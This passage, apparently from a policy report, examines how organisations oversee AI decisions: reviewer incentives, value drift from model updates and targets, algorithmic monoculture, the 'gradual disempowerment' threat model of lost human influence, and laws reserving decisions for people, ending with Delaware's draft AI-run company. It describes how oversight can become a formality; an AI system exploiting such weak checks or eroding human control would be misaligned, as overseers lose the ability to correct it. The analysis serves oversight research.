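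Overriding the machine can also make decisions worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm. These judges seemed to make good use of information that the algorithm lacked. They were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts misconduct poorly. Both groups had the same discretion and much the same files. With so few judges the explanation is tentative, but the finding that discretion improves some judges' decisions and worsens those of others fits the wider evidence. A court's average override rate is therefore a poor guide to whether its judges should have the final say.

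### When AI improves the review

Reviewers can also use AI to check other people's work. Each year, debt collectors ask the county court in Los Angeles for up to 30,000 default judgments, which are rulings against people who never responded to the claim. Staff attorneys spend about four minutes checking each case against more than a dozen requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases that the court had granted. In 4 per cent, a major defect should have prevented judgment, and in 10 per cent the court should have awarded less. Automation bias did not cause these errors, because tired people with four minutes per case miss things even when no machine is involved.

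The researchers built an assistant that checks a case against each legal requirement, recommends a finding, and highlights the sentence or table in the original filing that supports it. Of 66 law students, some used the assistant and the rest worked without it. All of them received the same 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Students with the assistant judged about 94 per cent of requirements correctly, compared with 88 per cent for the others, and took 26 per cent less time.

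The gains were largest when a reviewer had to search many pages for a single fact. Students with the assistant made 62 per cent fewer errors when checking the balance of the debt at the time the original lender wrote it off. They were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though these differences could be due to chance. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted a few on points that unassisted students had judged correctly.

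The highlighted passages probably explain much of this. A student who doubts the recommended payment date can click the citation and read the date in the complaint. Checking takes seconds, so the effort cost λ in Holstein and colleagues' formula is close to zero, and the student has little temptation to accept a worse answer. An explanation of the AI's reasoning would not have the same effect. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which such explanations increased people's reliance on incorrect advice.

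The improvement was less impressive for the most serious defects. There were only 11 in the test cases, and students caught nine with the assistant and eight without it. The evidence was better for claims that asked for too much money, where they caught 17 of 18 with the assistant and 11 without it. The students had more time than court staff and worked for a single session. Deference might grow after months with an assistant that is nearly always right, and the researchers plan a year-long study at the court that could detect this.

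### Rare errors and hard questions

These results are consistent because they involve two kinds of human review. A face-recognition operator checks the machine's answers, which are nearly always right, and contributes only by catching the rare error. The child-welfare worker who knows the family and the judge who reads the case report well work with the machine on a hard question. They bring information the machine doesn't have, and their effort often changes the answer.

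The incentive calculation applies to both monitoring and joint work if *p* is the chance that full effort would improve the outcome. In monitoring, *p* is the machine's error rate, which falls as the machine improves, but in joint work *p* can stay high. Suppose the bank sends an officer to visit firms whose accounts are hard to interpret, and a thorough visit would improve one decision in ten. A reward of 5 is then enough to keep effort at 0.5, however accurate the system has become on routine files. The bank can therefore afford to keep people working on hard cases even when keeping them alert on easy ones has become too expensive.

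The distinction also limits what a board can learn from Shaw and Nave's experiment. The puzzles had one right answer, which any participant could have checked in a minute or two. Participants worked alone, needed no knowledge of a business, and lost little by being wrong. Directors deciding whether to close the plant know the company, argue with one another and have reputations to protect, all of which should make them harder to mislead. But they cannot check a ten-year forecast in a minute or two. They also get no immediate feedback, which, together with payment, made participants reject more faulty answers. The 73 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often directors would accept bad advice, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

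A board can turn its joint work into monitoring if the directors only receive an agent's finished ranking the night before they decide. They can then do little except look for mistakes, so they have a monitor's weak incentives, and no one can plant sentinel decisions to strengthen those incentives. If the directors instead help frame the question and gather their own evidence, their effort has a good chance of changing the decision.

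As machines improve, some people who now work jointly with them will end up monitoring them, even if the procedure stays the same. The debt-collection assistant judged about 93 per cent of requirements correctly, so the students often had something to add. If a later version reached 99.9 per cent, the same people using the same screen would be looking for one mistake in a thousand judgements, and the 2026 experiment would no longer be a good guide to their performance.

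## How an organisation's values can shift without anyone choosing it

**Value drift** occurs when the values reflected in an organisation's decisions change, but nobody with the authority to change them chose to do so. These values are evident from what the decisions favour, such as cautious firms over ambitious ones, and may differ from what the directors believe or have written down. Reviewers check whether each decision meets the organisation's standards, so if the standards themselves are changing, they can check every case carefully and find nothing wrong.

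If a lender's board votes to stop lending to restaurants, it has changed its policy deliberately, so this is not value drift, even if the vote was unwise. Value drift also differs from a change in a model's own goals, because a lender's values can drift when its staff use the same model differently. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, 2025) uses a similar term for how language models acquire values during post-training, when developers tune a model that has already learned from text.

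Organisations also drift from their purposes without machines. Critics have accused some microfinance lenders of **mission drift**, meaning a move from the poorest borrowers to larger and safer loans. Value drift through machines can look similar but be faster and more uniform. One software update can change every lending decision overnight, whereas twenty loan officers rarely change their minds in the same week, and some of them will object.

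An invented lender, Harbour Mutual, illustrates four ways an organisation's values can shift without anyone choosing it. Its members founded it to lend to financially sound local firms that the big banks refuse. It now uses a language model, rented from a supplier, to recommend which applications to approve.

### A target replaces the purpose

Harbour Mutual's directors can't easily measure how well the lender serves sound firms that other banks refuse, but they can measure repayment. Last year the lender made 600 loans, 400 of them to firms that any bank would have accepted. Of those firms, 98 per cent repaid on time. The remaining 200 loans went to firms that other banks had refused, and 90 per cent of those repaid on time. The overall rate was 95.3 per cent, and the directors set a target of 97 per cent.

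If the system keeps all 400 safe loans and can't predict which firms within each group will default, it can meet the target only by cutting the other loans from 200 to 57. Of the 143 firms that lose out, about 129 would have repaid on time.

Repayment has improved and each refusal looks defensible, but the lender has largely stopped lending to the firms it exists to serve. The directors set the target but did not choose this result. Human officers would drift under the same target, much as case managers using nH Predict had reason to shorten nursing-home stays. But some officers would probably make an exception for a florist they believed in, and a system that simply optimises the target would not. The directors could detect this drift by also counting loans to firms that other banks have refused.

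### The supplier changes the model

Next, the supplier replaces the model with a new version that gives more weight to a thin cash reserve. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI agents, explains that an organisation can easily miss such a change because its usual approval procedures do not apply to changes made by a supplier.

A new version of a model can apply a very different standard from the last one. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) gave twenty models the same instructions for reviewing papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share rated as worth accepting was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) than with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Two versions of Gemini differed by 53 points on 60 papers. The Opus update mostly made the reviews stricter and changed the ranking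 of papers much less. On another 57 papers, the two versions' rankings had a correlation of 0.73, although the share rated as worth accepting fell by 44 points.

Random variation can't explain this, because running either Opus version again on about two dozen papers moved only one across the threshold. Even when the prompt said that about 30 per cent of papers are accepted, the earlier version favoured accepting 92 per cent and the later one 12 per cent. Human reviewers favoured acceptance in 31 per cent of their reviews of the same papers.

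Harbour Mutual's directors would probably notice if approvals halved, but they would find it much harder to notice a change in which people the system favours. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, while varying only the founder's name and university. In September 2025 and again a year later, Facchini sent identical prompts to GPT-4.1 under the same dated model name, 5,400 times each time. The average advantage for founders from elite universities fell from about 17,000 to 13,000 euros, and the advantage of a French name over a white American one disappeared. The overall pattern of preferences changed by more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.005), but no single preference passed the study's strictest test. Facchini also could not tell whether the supplier had replaced the model or only changed how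 it ran.

Facchini could no longer use the three other models from 2025 in the same form. DeepSeek's replacement still favoured elite founders. The gap between elite and other founders in the chance of getting funded rose from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in the amounts that funded founders received fell from about 30,000 to 9,000 euros. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have concluded that the preference had weakened. Suppliers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, and failed to give the promised notice in both cases that Facchini could check.

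Smaller pieces of evidence also show that models change over time. *The Moving Target* (2026) tested four families of open-source models on questions about trustworthiness and found that scores shifted by an average of 6 to 9 percentage points between generations. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that moral judgements changed under the same model name, with no notice from the provider. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a model name that the supplier can reassign to updated versions. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. None of these studies followed a real organisation, so they show that the models change, but not how often staff notice and correct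 for it.

### Lenders come to decide alike

When Harbour Mutual refused a florist a loan, she could once try a nearby lender that cared more about the owner's character than about cash reserves. If both lenders now follow the same model, both refuse her. Their values have converged, although neither board wanted to be like the other.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for this effect in records from pymetrics, a company whose software scored job applicants on how they played online games. The records cover about 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. On average, the software recommended rejecting 42 per cent of applications. Among people who applied for ten positions, it recommended rejecting 4 per cent for all ten. If the ten results had been independent and every position equally selective, that would have happened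 to about 1 applicant in 6,000. Positions vary in selectivity, so that figure is too low, but the researchers' own comparison also found more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce. Data from an earlier study, which sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, showed no such excess.

When the researchers ran every applicant through every model, each applicant was recommended by at least one, which suggests that people who fail ten times are not simply poor candidates. The employers had chosen which of their own staff the software should learn from, but this tailoring did not make the results independent.

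Switching suppliers may not restore the differences. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make similar mistakes. Facchini found the preference for elite universities in models from all five suppliers tested.

It is less clear how much harm uniformity does. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm everywhere makes it more likely that the same people are shut out. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes from a mathematical model of hiring that the practice poses no grave risk to overall welfare, though overall welfare could stay high even if the same florist lost every time. Markets also react, which is another reason for optimism. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which prices, capacities and ratings responded to the AI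 agents' choices. The agents showed extreme agreement on the first day, but whether this lasted depended on the market's institutions.

If every other lender refuses florists, a lender that accepts them faces no competition for the creditworthy ones. But someone must still be willing to judge florists differently, and machines may be bad at this. The freight study cites experiments by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models kept making the same choices as each other even when the rewards favoured differing, whereas people diverged.

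### Staff stop debating hard cases

Before Harbour Mutual had the model, its loan officers met every Thursday to discuss difficult applications. One came from a baker who had defaulted on an earlier loan while nursing her dying husband. After arguing for an hour, the officers agreed that a default during a family illness should count for less, and they followed that rule from then on. The model now settles such cases in seconds, and the officers no longer hold the meeting.

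Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, calls the danger **capacity dissolution**. An institution keeps making good decisions but loses the ability to explain, challenge or revise them. Yao distinguishes this from ordinary loss of skill. The officers may still be able to read a balance sheet, and applicants may still have a right of appeal, but nobody practises asking what the lender's rules are for. Each successful delegation also removes a chance to learn how to supervise delegation, so the loss is self-reinforcing.

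Yao's argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. The best evidence on how automation affects professional skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after four Polish endoscopy centres introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found a precancerous growth in 22.4 per cent of colonoscopies, down from 28.4 per cent before. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall. Spotting a growth is also a different skill from arguing about what a lender owes to a widow, and nobody seems to have measured how automation affects the second.

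### Whether decisions change norms

Harbour Mutual's rule about family illness came out of a decision. This is the central idea of den Hond and Moser (2026), in *Morality and Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, who argue that AI can change morality even when its output contains no errors or bias. The argument, which Moser and colleagues set out at greater length, runs roughly as follows:

1. People form and revise their moral norms partly by making decisions, and do not just apply norms they already have.
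2. AI systems now make or shape many decisions.
3. They reach those decisions differently from people.
4. Therefore their use will change people's norms, even if every decision is accurate and unbiased.

The baker's case shows why accuracy does not protect against this. When she applied, the lender's standard treated all defaults alike. A system that applied this standard perfectly would have refused her without error, and nothing would have prompted the lender to change the standard.

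The evidence that decisions change norms is weak. Moser and colleagues point to fitness trackers, which encourage people to think of health as a set of numbers. They also cite research in which children learned to address a voice assistant in a commanding tone that their parents found rude. These examples show new habits, which may or may not become new norms. In the die-rolling experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people cheated more when they could give a machine a vague goal, but the researchers measured choices on the day, not lasting beliefs.

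*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) comes closer to a test. It proposes that people and language models learn from each other in a loop that gradually narrows the range of ideas. The paper reports that the diversity of concepts in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, fell around the release of new model versions, and presents this as partial support for the hypothesis. Less varied conversation does not by itself show that people's sense of right and wrong has changed.

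A lender with 40 branches could test this argument directly by introducing a system in 20 of them, chosen at random, and asking officers in all 40 to judge the same invented cases each year. If the officers in the automated branches moved towards the system's judgements, or stopped revising their own, this would be good evidence for the argument.

Even if the argument is right, it shows only that norms will change, as they have with many earlier technologies. Den Hond and Moser suggest that people rely too much on AI because they treat it as human, which would be some reason for concern. Moser and colleagues go further and expect morality to become poorer. They argue that trying to keep machines under human control may itself teach people to treat morality as a set of fixed inputs. Their argument depends on the view that machines can only reckon, which language models make less convincing.

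### From organisations to society

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a related argument about whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy.

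Organisations have always needed people's work, so it is easy to overlook how that need restrains them. For example, subordinates may refuse an improper order. Kulveit and colleagues fear that such restraints will disappear as AI replaces human labour and thought. Competition drives the change, since a company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that does not. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and so have less reason to listen to their citizens.

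Kulveit and colleagues also expect problems in one system to spread to the others. Companies can use profits from automation to influence the law. A government might support people who have lost their jobs to AI, but those people would then rely on a state that no longer needed them. No AI has to seek power for this to happen, and each may do exactly what its user asked. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly in extinction. They add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

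Jedlička (2026) makes the main published objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that such scenarios are too technologically deterministic. They include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, and they depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, perhaps well before the technology arrives. The public quarrel of November 2026 about handing decisions to AI is a small example. The criticism is only partly fair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, regulation and cultural resistance, but argue that AI weakens all three. Jedlička shows that more outcomes are possible than they describe, but does not show that resistance would succeed.

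Societies also probably don't look after people only because they need their labour. Rich democracies pay pensions to millions of people who have stopped working. But pensioners vote and have working relatives, so their treatment is little evidence of how people would fare in a society where hardly anyone works.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. This figure would be useful but hard to collect, because a board that approves an AI system's ranking without understanding it will report that people made the decision.

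### Steadier machines and welcome changes

Human organisations are not very stable either. If a fifth of Harbour Mutual's officers leave each year, about a third of the original officers remain after five years, and the newcomers bring their own ideas about who deserves a loan. A lender that runs a fixed model on its own computers, with written instructions, could apply the same standards in 2031 as it does now. Facchini's warning does not apply to such models, because no supplier can change them.

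Rented models can also be consistent for a while. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* found that Claude models gave the same answers to identical moral questions 97.5 to 98.8 per cent of the time when retested two to four weeks later. A GPT model did so only 85.6 per cent of the time, even when retested within days. *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) found mostly stable moral profiles across six language-model platforms. This consistency helps when similar cases should be treated alike, but a fixed model trained before the baker applied would have kept refusing people like her.

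Some drift is moral improvement. A loan officer in the 1960s who quietly stopped asking married women for a husband's signature changed the lender's values without authority, but few people now would object. AI models can also drift for the better. In Facchini's test of GPT-4.1, the disadvantage for founders with Chinese degrees shrank by 60 per cent in a year, and the disadvantage for those with British degrees shrank by 79 per cent. If those disadvantages were unjustified, an investor using the model became fairer without deciding to. In Guo's study, neutral rewrites of the later Opus version's critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the earlier version. In a check of 30 papers, the text supported 83 per cent of the later version's points and 87 per cent of the earlier one's, so the later version may be more thorough and not just harsher.

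Value drift is not always bad, but an organisation that doesn't know about an improvement can't protect it. The next update might restore the old disadvantages, again without anyone choosing it.

### Measuring drift

Harbour Mutual could keep a set of 200 old applications and run them through the system every month and after every update. Some answers will change by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reviews work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found that two models gave a different answer 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of the time when asked again. The direction of the changes is therefore more informative than their number. If 14 answers changed and 13 of them went from approval to refusal, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 550 tries. The lender should also record how the system ranks the applications, since a new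 version may keep the same order but change the threshold for approval.

The lender can use old files to detect a change in the model, but not to find out whether its officers would still agree with the model. For that, it can run a yearly check like the bank's, in which officers decide some new files without the system's advice. The officers' own standards may also be changing, so the lender should include some old files, with the names altered, and give them to people who have not seen them before.

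| System's answers on old files | Officers' answers on old files | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Steady | An update or a new instruction changed how the system weighs cases |
| Steady | Changed | The officers' standards have moved, perhaps towards the system's |
| Changed | Changed | Both have moved, possibly because of a new policy |
| Steady | Steady | A change in the approval rate probably reflects different applicants |

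Comparing outcomes over several years also helps to identify the cause. If officers and the system disagree less each year because the officers' answers on the old files are moving closer to the system's, the lender is losing an independent standard, even though its agreement figures look better. If the officers' blind decisions still favour firms that other banks refuse and the system's do not, the repayment target is a likely cause.

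A sample of 100 files is enough to detect a shift as large as the one Guo found, but not a slight preference for some applicants over others, because the margin of error is about 10 percentage points when roughly half are approved. Facchini needed thousands of runs to study preferences of that kind. A lender can run its system that many times, but it can't have its officers judge that many files. The officers' answers are also only a comparison, and where they differ from the system's, the directors still have to decide which the lender should follow.

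## Laws that reserve decisions for people

Harbour Mutual's directors can choose between their model and their officers only where the law allows it. Several laws give people a role in decisions that a machine could make alone, but the roles differ widely. One way to compare these laws is by what happens if no person acts.

| What the law demands | Example | If no person acts |
|---|---|---|
| A human decision | California's SB 1120, on refusing medical care | The insurer cannot refuse the care |
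| Human review afterwards | Article 22(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation | The machine's decision stands |
| A human able to intervene | Article 14 of the EU AI Act | The machine's output can take effect |
| A person who is liable | Directors' duties in company law | The decision stands, and the directors may have to answer for it |

Only a demand for a human decision stops the process when nobody is paying attention. The other demands depend on somebody noticing a problem.

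### Refusing medical care in California

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to state-regulated health plans and insurers, and to contractors who review claims for them. These companies may use software to help check whether a treatment is medically necessary, but only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question, may deny, delay or modify care on that ground. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The software must not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

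The ban covers refusals only, so a program may approve a hip operation in seconds. This division of work makes sense if a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful approval. The insurer still saves time on easy approvals, and its clinicians spend their time on requests that might be refused.

The law would have done little for the patients in the nH Predict dispute, even if they had lived in California, because they belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, and federal law overrides most state rules for those plans. Employers that pay their staff's medical bills themselves also mostly fall outside state insurance law.

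An organisation can appear to comply with such a law by having a person sign decisions that software makes. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work. At five minutes per claim, it would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 75 doctors working full time for those two months. Cigna replied that the process covered common, inexpensive procedures and took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. SB 1120 now lists what a reviewer must consider, but it sets no minimum time and no maximum caseload. A regulator who suspects rubber-stamping would have to compare the time reviewers spent with the length of the files.

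### Credit scores and Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they never object. The article binds the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data.

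Article 22 protects only individuals. Harbour Mutual could let its model refuse a loan to a limited company but not, in principle, to a florist who trades under her own name. The article does not cover the manufacturer's decision to close its plant, though it could apply if software alone picked which employees to dismiss.

Article 22 has exceptions for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law, or made with the explicit consent of the person affected. It also covers only "solely" automated decisions, so an organisation could try to avoid it by adding a human reviewer. European data protection authorities have therefore issued guidance that token involvement does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

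In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court was not satisfied that this review was much more than symbolic, and treated the closures as automated decisions.

The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 dealt with another way around the rule, in which one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. A woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, sent the lender a poor score. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained its general method but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information while the lender made the decision.

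The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how the score worked. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court attached the legal duties to whoever held real authority. By the same reasoning, a supplier whose software ranks job applicants might legally be making decisions if employers nearly always follow the ranking, although each national court would have to examine the facts.

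The judgment does not define "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. That is good evidence of influence but not proof, since the banks' officers might have refused most of the same people without seeing the score. To show this, a bank would need to test how its officers decide when they can't see the score. Without such a test, it can only cite its rule book, which records who has formal authority.

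### Review after the decision

When an organisation relies on the exception for contracts or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. The organisation complies if someone with the power to change the result looks at the case again.

A reviewer who sees only the same score will probably reach the same result, so this duty can also become a formality. To challenge the result, the applicant needs to know how it was reached. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a copy of the algorithm would not be enough. The case concerned an Austrian customer who could not get a mobile phone contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check.

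Even with a good explanation, the person a decision goes against has to start the review. Hardly any of the patients in the nH Predict dispute appealed. El Cronista's *New privacy law* reports that from January 2027 Delaware residents can act earlier, by opting out of certain automated decisions that could significantly affect their jobs, housing or finances. The law will apply to companies that handle the data of at least 10,000 consumers, down from 35,000. But people can opt out only if they know beforehand that a machine will decide.

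### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, but it does not require a person to make each decision. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article sets duties for organisations that use these systems. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) summarises these duties as requirements for competence and training. The organisations must also give overseers the authority to act.

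The EU AI Act's *Article 14* comes closest to requiring a human decision where a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer missed a fifth of false matches, independently of the other, both would miss only 4 per cent. The real figure would be higher, because a lookalike who fools one reviewer is likely to fool the other. However, the article lets EU or national law waive this rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do some of the worst harm.

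The article is unusual in naming a psychological problem. It requires suppliers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on suppliers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that the duty is hard to enforce. In the earlier bank example, the software supplier could meet the duty by displaying a warning on every screen. The bank's officers would still have good reason to defer, because the bank gives them six minutes per file and scores them on agreement.

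How seriously companies take Article 14 will depend largely on how regulators test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have attended a course. To find out whether staff would press the button, the inspector has to plant errors and count how many the staff catch. Checklists are much cheaper, but an organisation could pass one with reviewers who never reject anything.

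The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, gave companies more time to prepare by postponing the rules on high-risk AI systems. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, workforce management, credit and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late, but the new dates do not depend on either being ready.

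Systems on the market by those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside Article 14 for years. It is less clear what happens when the supplier replaces the language model inside the tool. Guo found that such an update can make a system's verdicts much stricter, even if the screens and procedures around it stay the same.

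None of this applies to the decision to close the plant. The listed areas include decisions about individual workers, so software that chose which of the 600 to dismiss would probably count as high-risk. Software that recommended the closure itself, or a merger, would not. The rules on directors govern decisions of that kind.

### Control over weapons

In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made similar commitments in 2022. These commitments are political, so no court can enforce them, and outsiders can hardly verify them. For other weapons, a Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not always require a person to approve each target. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let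 the US military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, arguing that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Defense Department insisted on using them for any lawful purpose. The government then told its agencies to stop using Claude and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. The dispute was also about whether a supplier may impose by contract a limit that the law does not. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, adds that a human final say may mean little once AI has cut the time for choosing a target from hours to minutes or seconds.

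### Why directors cannot hand over their judgement

Company law focuses more on who must answer for a decision than on how it is made. Under Delaware law, which governs more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the board either manages the company or directs those who do, and every director must be a human being. Directors may rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and on experts chosen with reasonable care, so they need not repeat an engineer's calculations. But they must inform themselves and then decide, and they may not sign away their core management duties. British law similarly requires directors to exercise independent judgement.

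Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, explains that owners give managers discretion because nobody can write instructions for every event. A manager told to buy materials at a fixed price will miss a fall in the market, and one told to buy at the lowest price may buy faulty goods. Managers can also abuse or neglect their discretion, so the law imposes duties of care and loyalty on them. If directors passed their discretion to somebody who owed no such duties, shareholders would bear the same risk without that protection.

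Fagan argues that these duties matter less as decisions become computable, and that a manager in a highly automated company becomes more like a trustee who looks after property. This is plausible for buying materials but much less so for closing a plant, where the directors have to decide what the company owes its workers as well as estimate what it will earn.

Directors can breach their duties by approving a decision without examining it properly, even if the result is good. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union had agreed to sell the company after a two-hour meeting. They relied on a 20-minute presentation by the chief executive, and did not read the merger agreement or ask how he had arrived at the price. Delaware's Supreme Court found them grossly negligent, even though the price was well above the market value of the shares. In an Australian case in 2011, directors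 of the property group Centro had relied on managers and auditors when they approved accounts that classed about 1.5 billion Australian dollars of short-term debt as long-term. The court held that they should have read the accounts carefully enough to notice the mistake themselves.

A board that adopted an AI agent's ranking without understanding it would be in a similar position, however accurate the agent was. Delaware protects directors who rely on experts, but the statute refers to a "person", so it is unsettled whether the protection covers directors who rely directly on an AI system. Directors would be safer if an officer examined the analysis and presented it to them, though this helps the company only if the officer actually examines it.

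Directors' duties can become a formality too. Courts rarely question a business decision that followed a proper procedure, so a board can protect itself with long minutes and an adviser's opinion. After *Van Gorkom*, Delaware also allowed companies to excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large ones did. Directors can still have to pay for disloyalty or bad faith, but a director who merely fails to question an AI system's analysis faces little financial risk.

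Liability rules can also bind organisations without singling out any individual. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A Canadian tribunal understood Air Canada to be making that argument about its chatbot.

### Delaware's proposal for companies run by AI

Delaware is considering a type of company that would have no directors and need no staff. The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage the AIC and conduct its business, and the AIC could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Its single owner, called the member, could alter the agent or dissolve the company, and would owe the company duties of loyalty and care.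 The agent would owe no such duties, but it would have to follow the operating agreement and record every action.

Unlike the directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation, who must be human, the manager of an AIC would have to be non-human under this draft. If an AIC lost its agent, the owner would have to run it temporarily and appoint another agent within 30 days. A court could dissolve an AIC that had gone without an agent for that long.

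#### The sandbox and its safeguards

AICs could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can exempt participants from particular rules. The Delaware General Assembly's draft requires the state to open the sandbox within six months of enactment and lets it run for 30 months. The Act would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it. Each test could last up to 24 months, so only companies that started in the sandbox's first six months could use the full period.

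A committee with ten voting members would decide who takes part in the sandbox, normally within 30 days. The voting members would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, or people they designate. The Secretary of State would chair the committee, administer the sandbox, appoint two of the other members and set the minimum capital. Applicants could not appeal against the committee's decisions, and the records they submitted would be exempt from public disclosure.

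The draft contains several real safeguards:

- An AIC could do business only with other organisations, not with individuals, and could not engage in banking.
- Before dealing with anyone, it would have to name its owner and disclose the liability shield, the end date of the test and the fact that the state does not endorse it.
- The owner would have to swear that it could shut the agent down.
- The Secretary of State could suspend a test immediately on reasonable grounds.
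- Criminal and consumer protection law would still apply.

The June draft requires the log but omits two protections that commentators describe. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reports that an attorney would review the agent's logs. *Delaware Takes Steps Towards The "AI Corporation"* (2026), a review by the law firm Fasken, describes limits built into the agent, which would have to check each action against them before taking it. The committee could add both protections by rule.

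#### How far the owner is protected

Most of the controversy concerns the owner's liability. Under the draft, the owner would not be liable for what the AIC did if the company had adequate capital at the time. The owner would lose that protection by using the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or by knowingly or carelessly letting it act outside its stated purpose. The draft's definition of "willful" favours victims because it includes owners who should have known that the conduct was unlawful.

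Another provision could make the liability shield much weaker than either side in the debate assumes. The owner must keep adding capital so that the company's assets exceed its debts plus the minimum capital, and creditors may enforce this duty. Suppose an AIC with 2 million dollars, no debts and a minimum capital of 1 million causes 10 million dollars of damage to a warehouse. On one reading, the owner owes nothing, because the company had enough capital when the damage occurred. On the other, the owner must now add just over 9 million dollars, enough to cover the damage in full. The draft also states that owners are not liable for the company's debts merely because they own it. A court might well prefer the first reading for that reason, though legislators could remove the ambiguity by adding a sentence to the draft.

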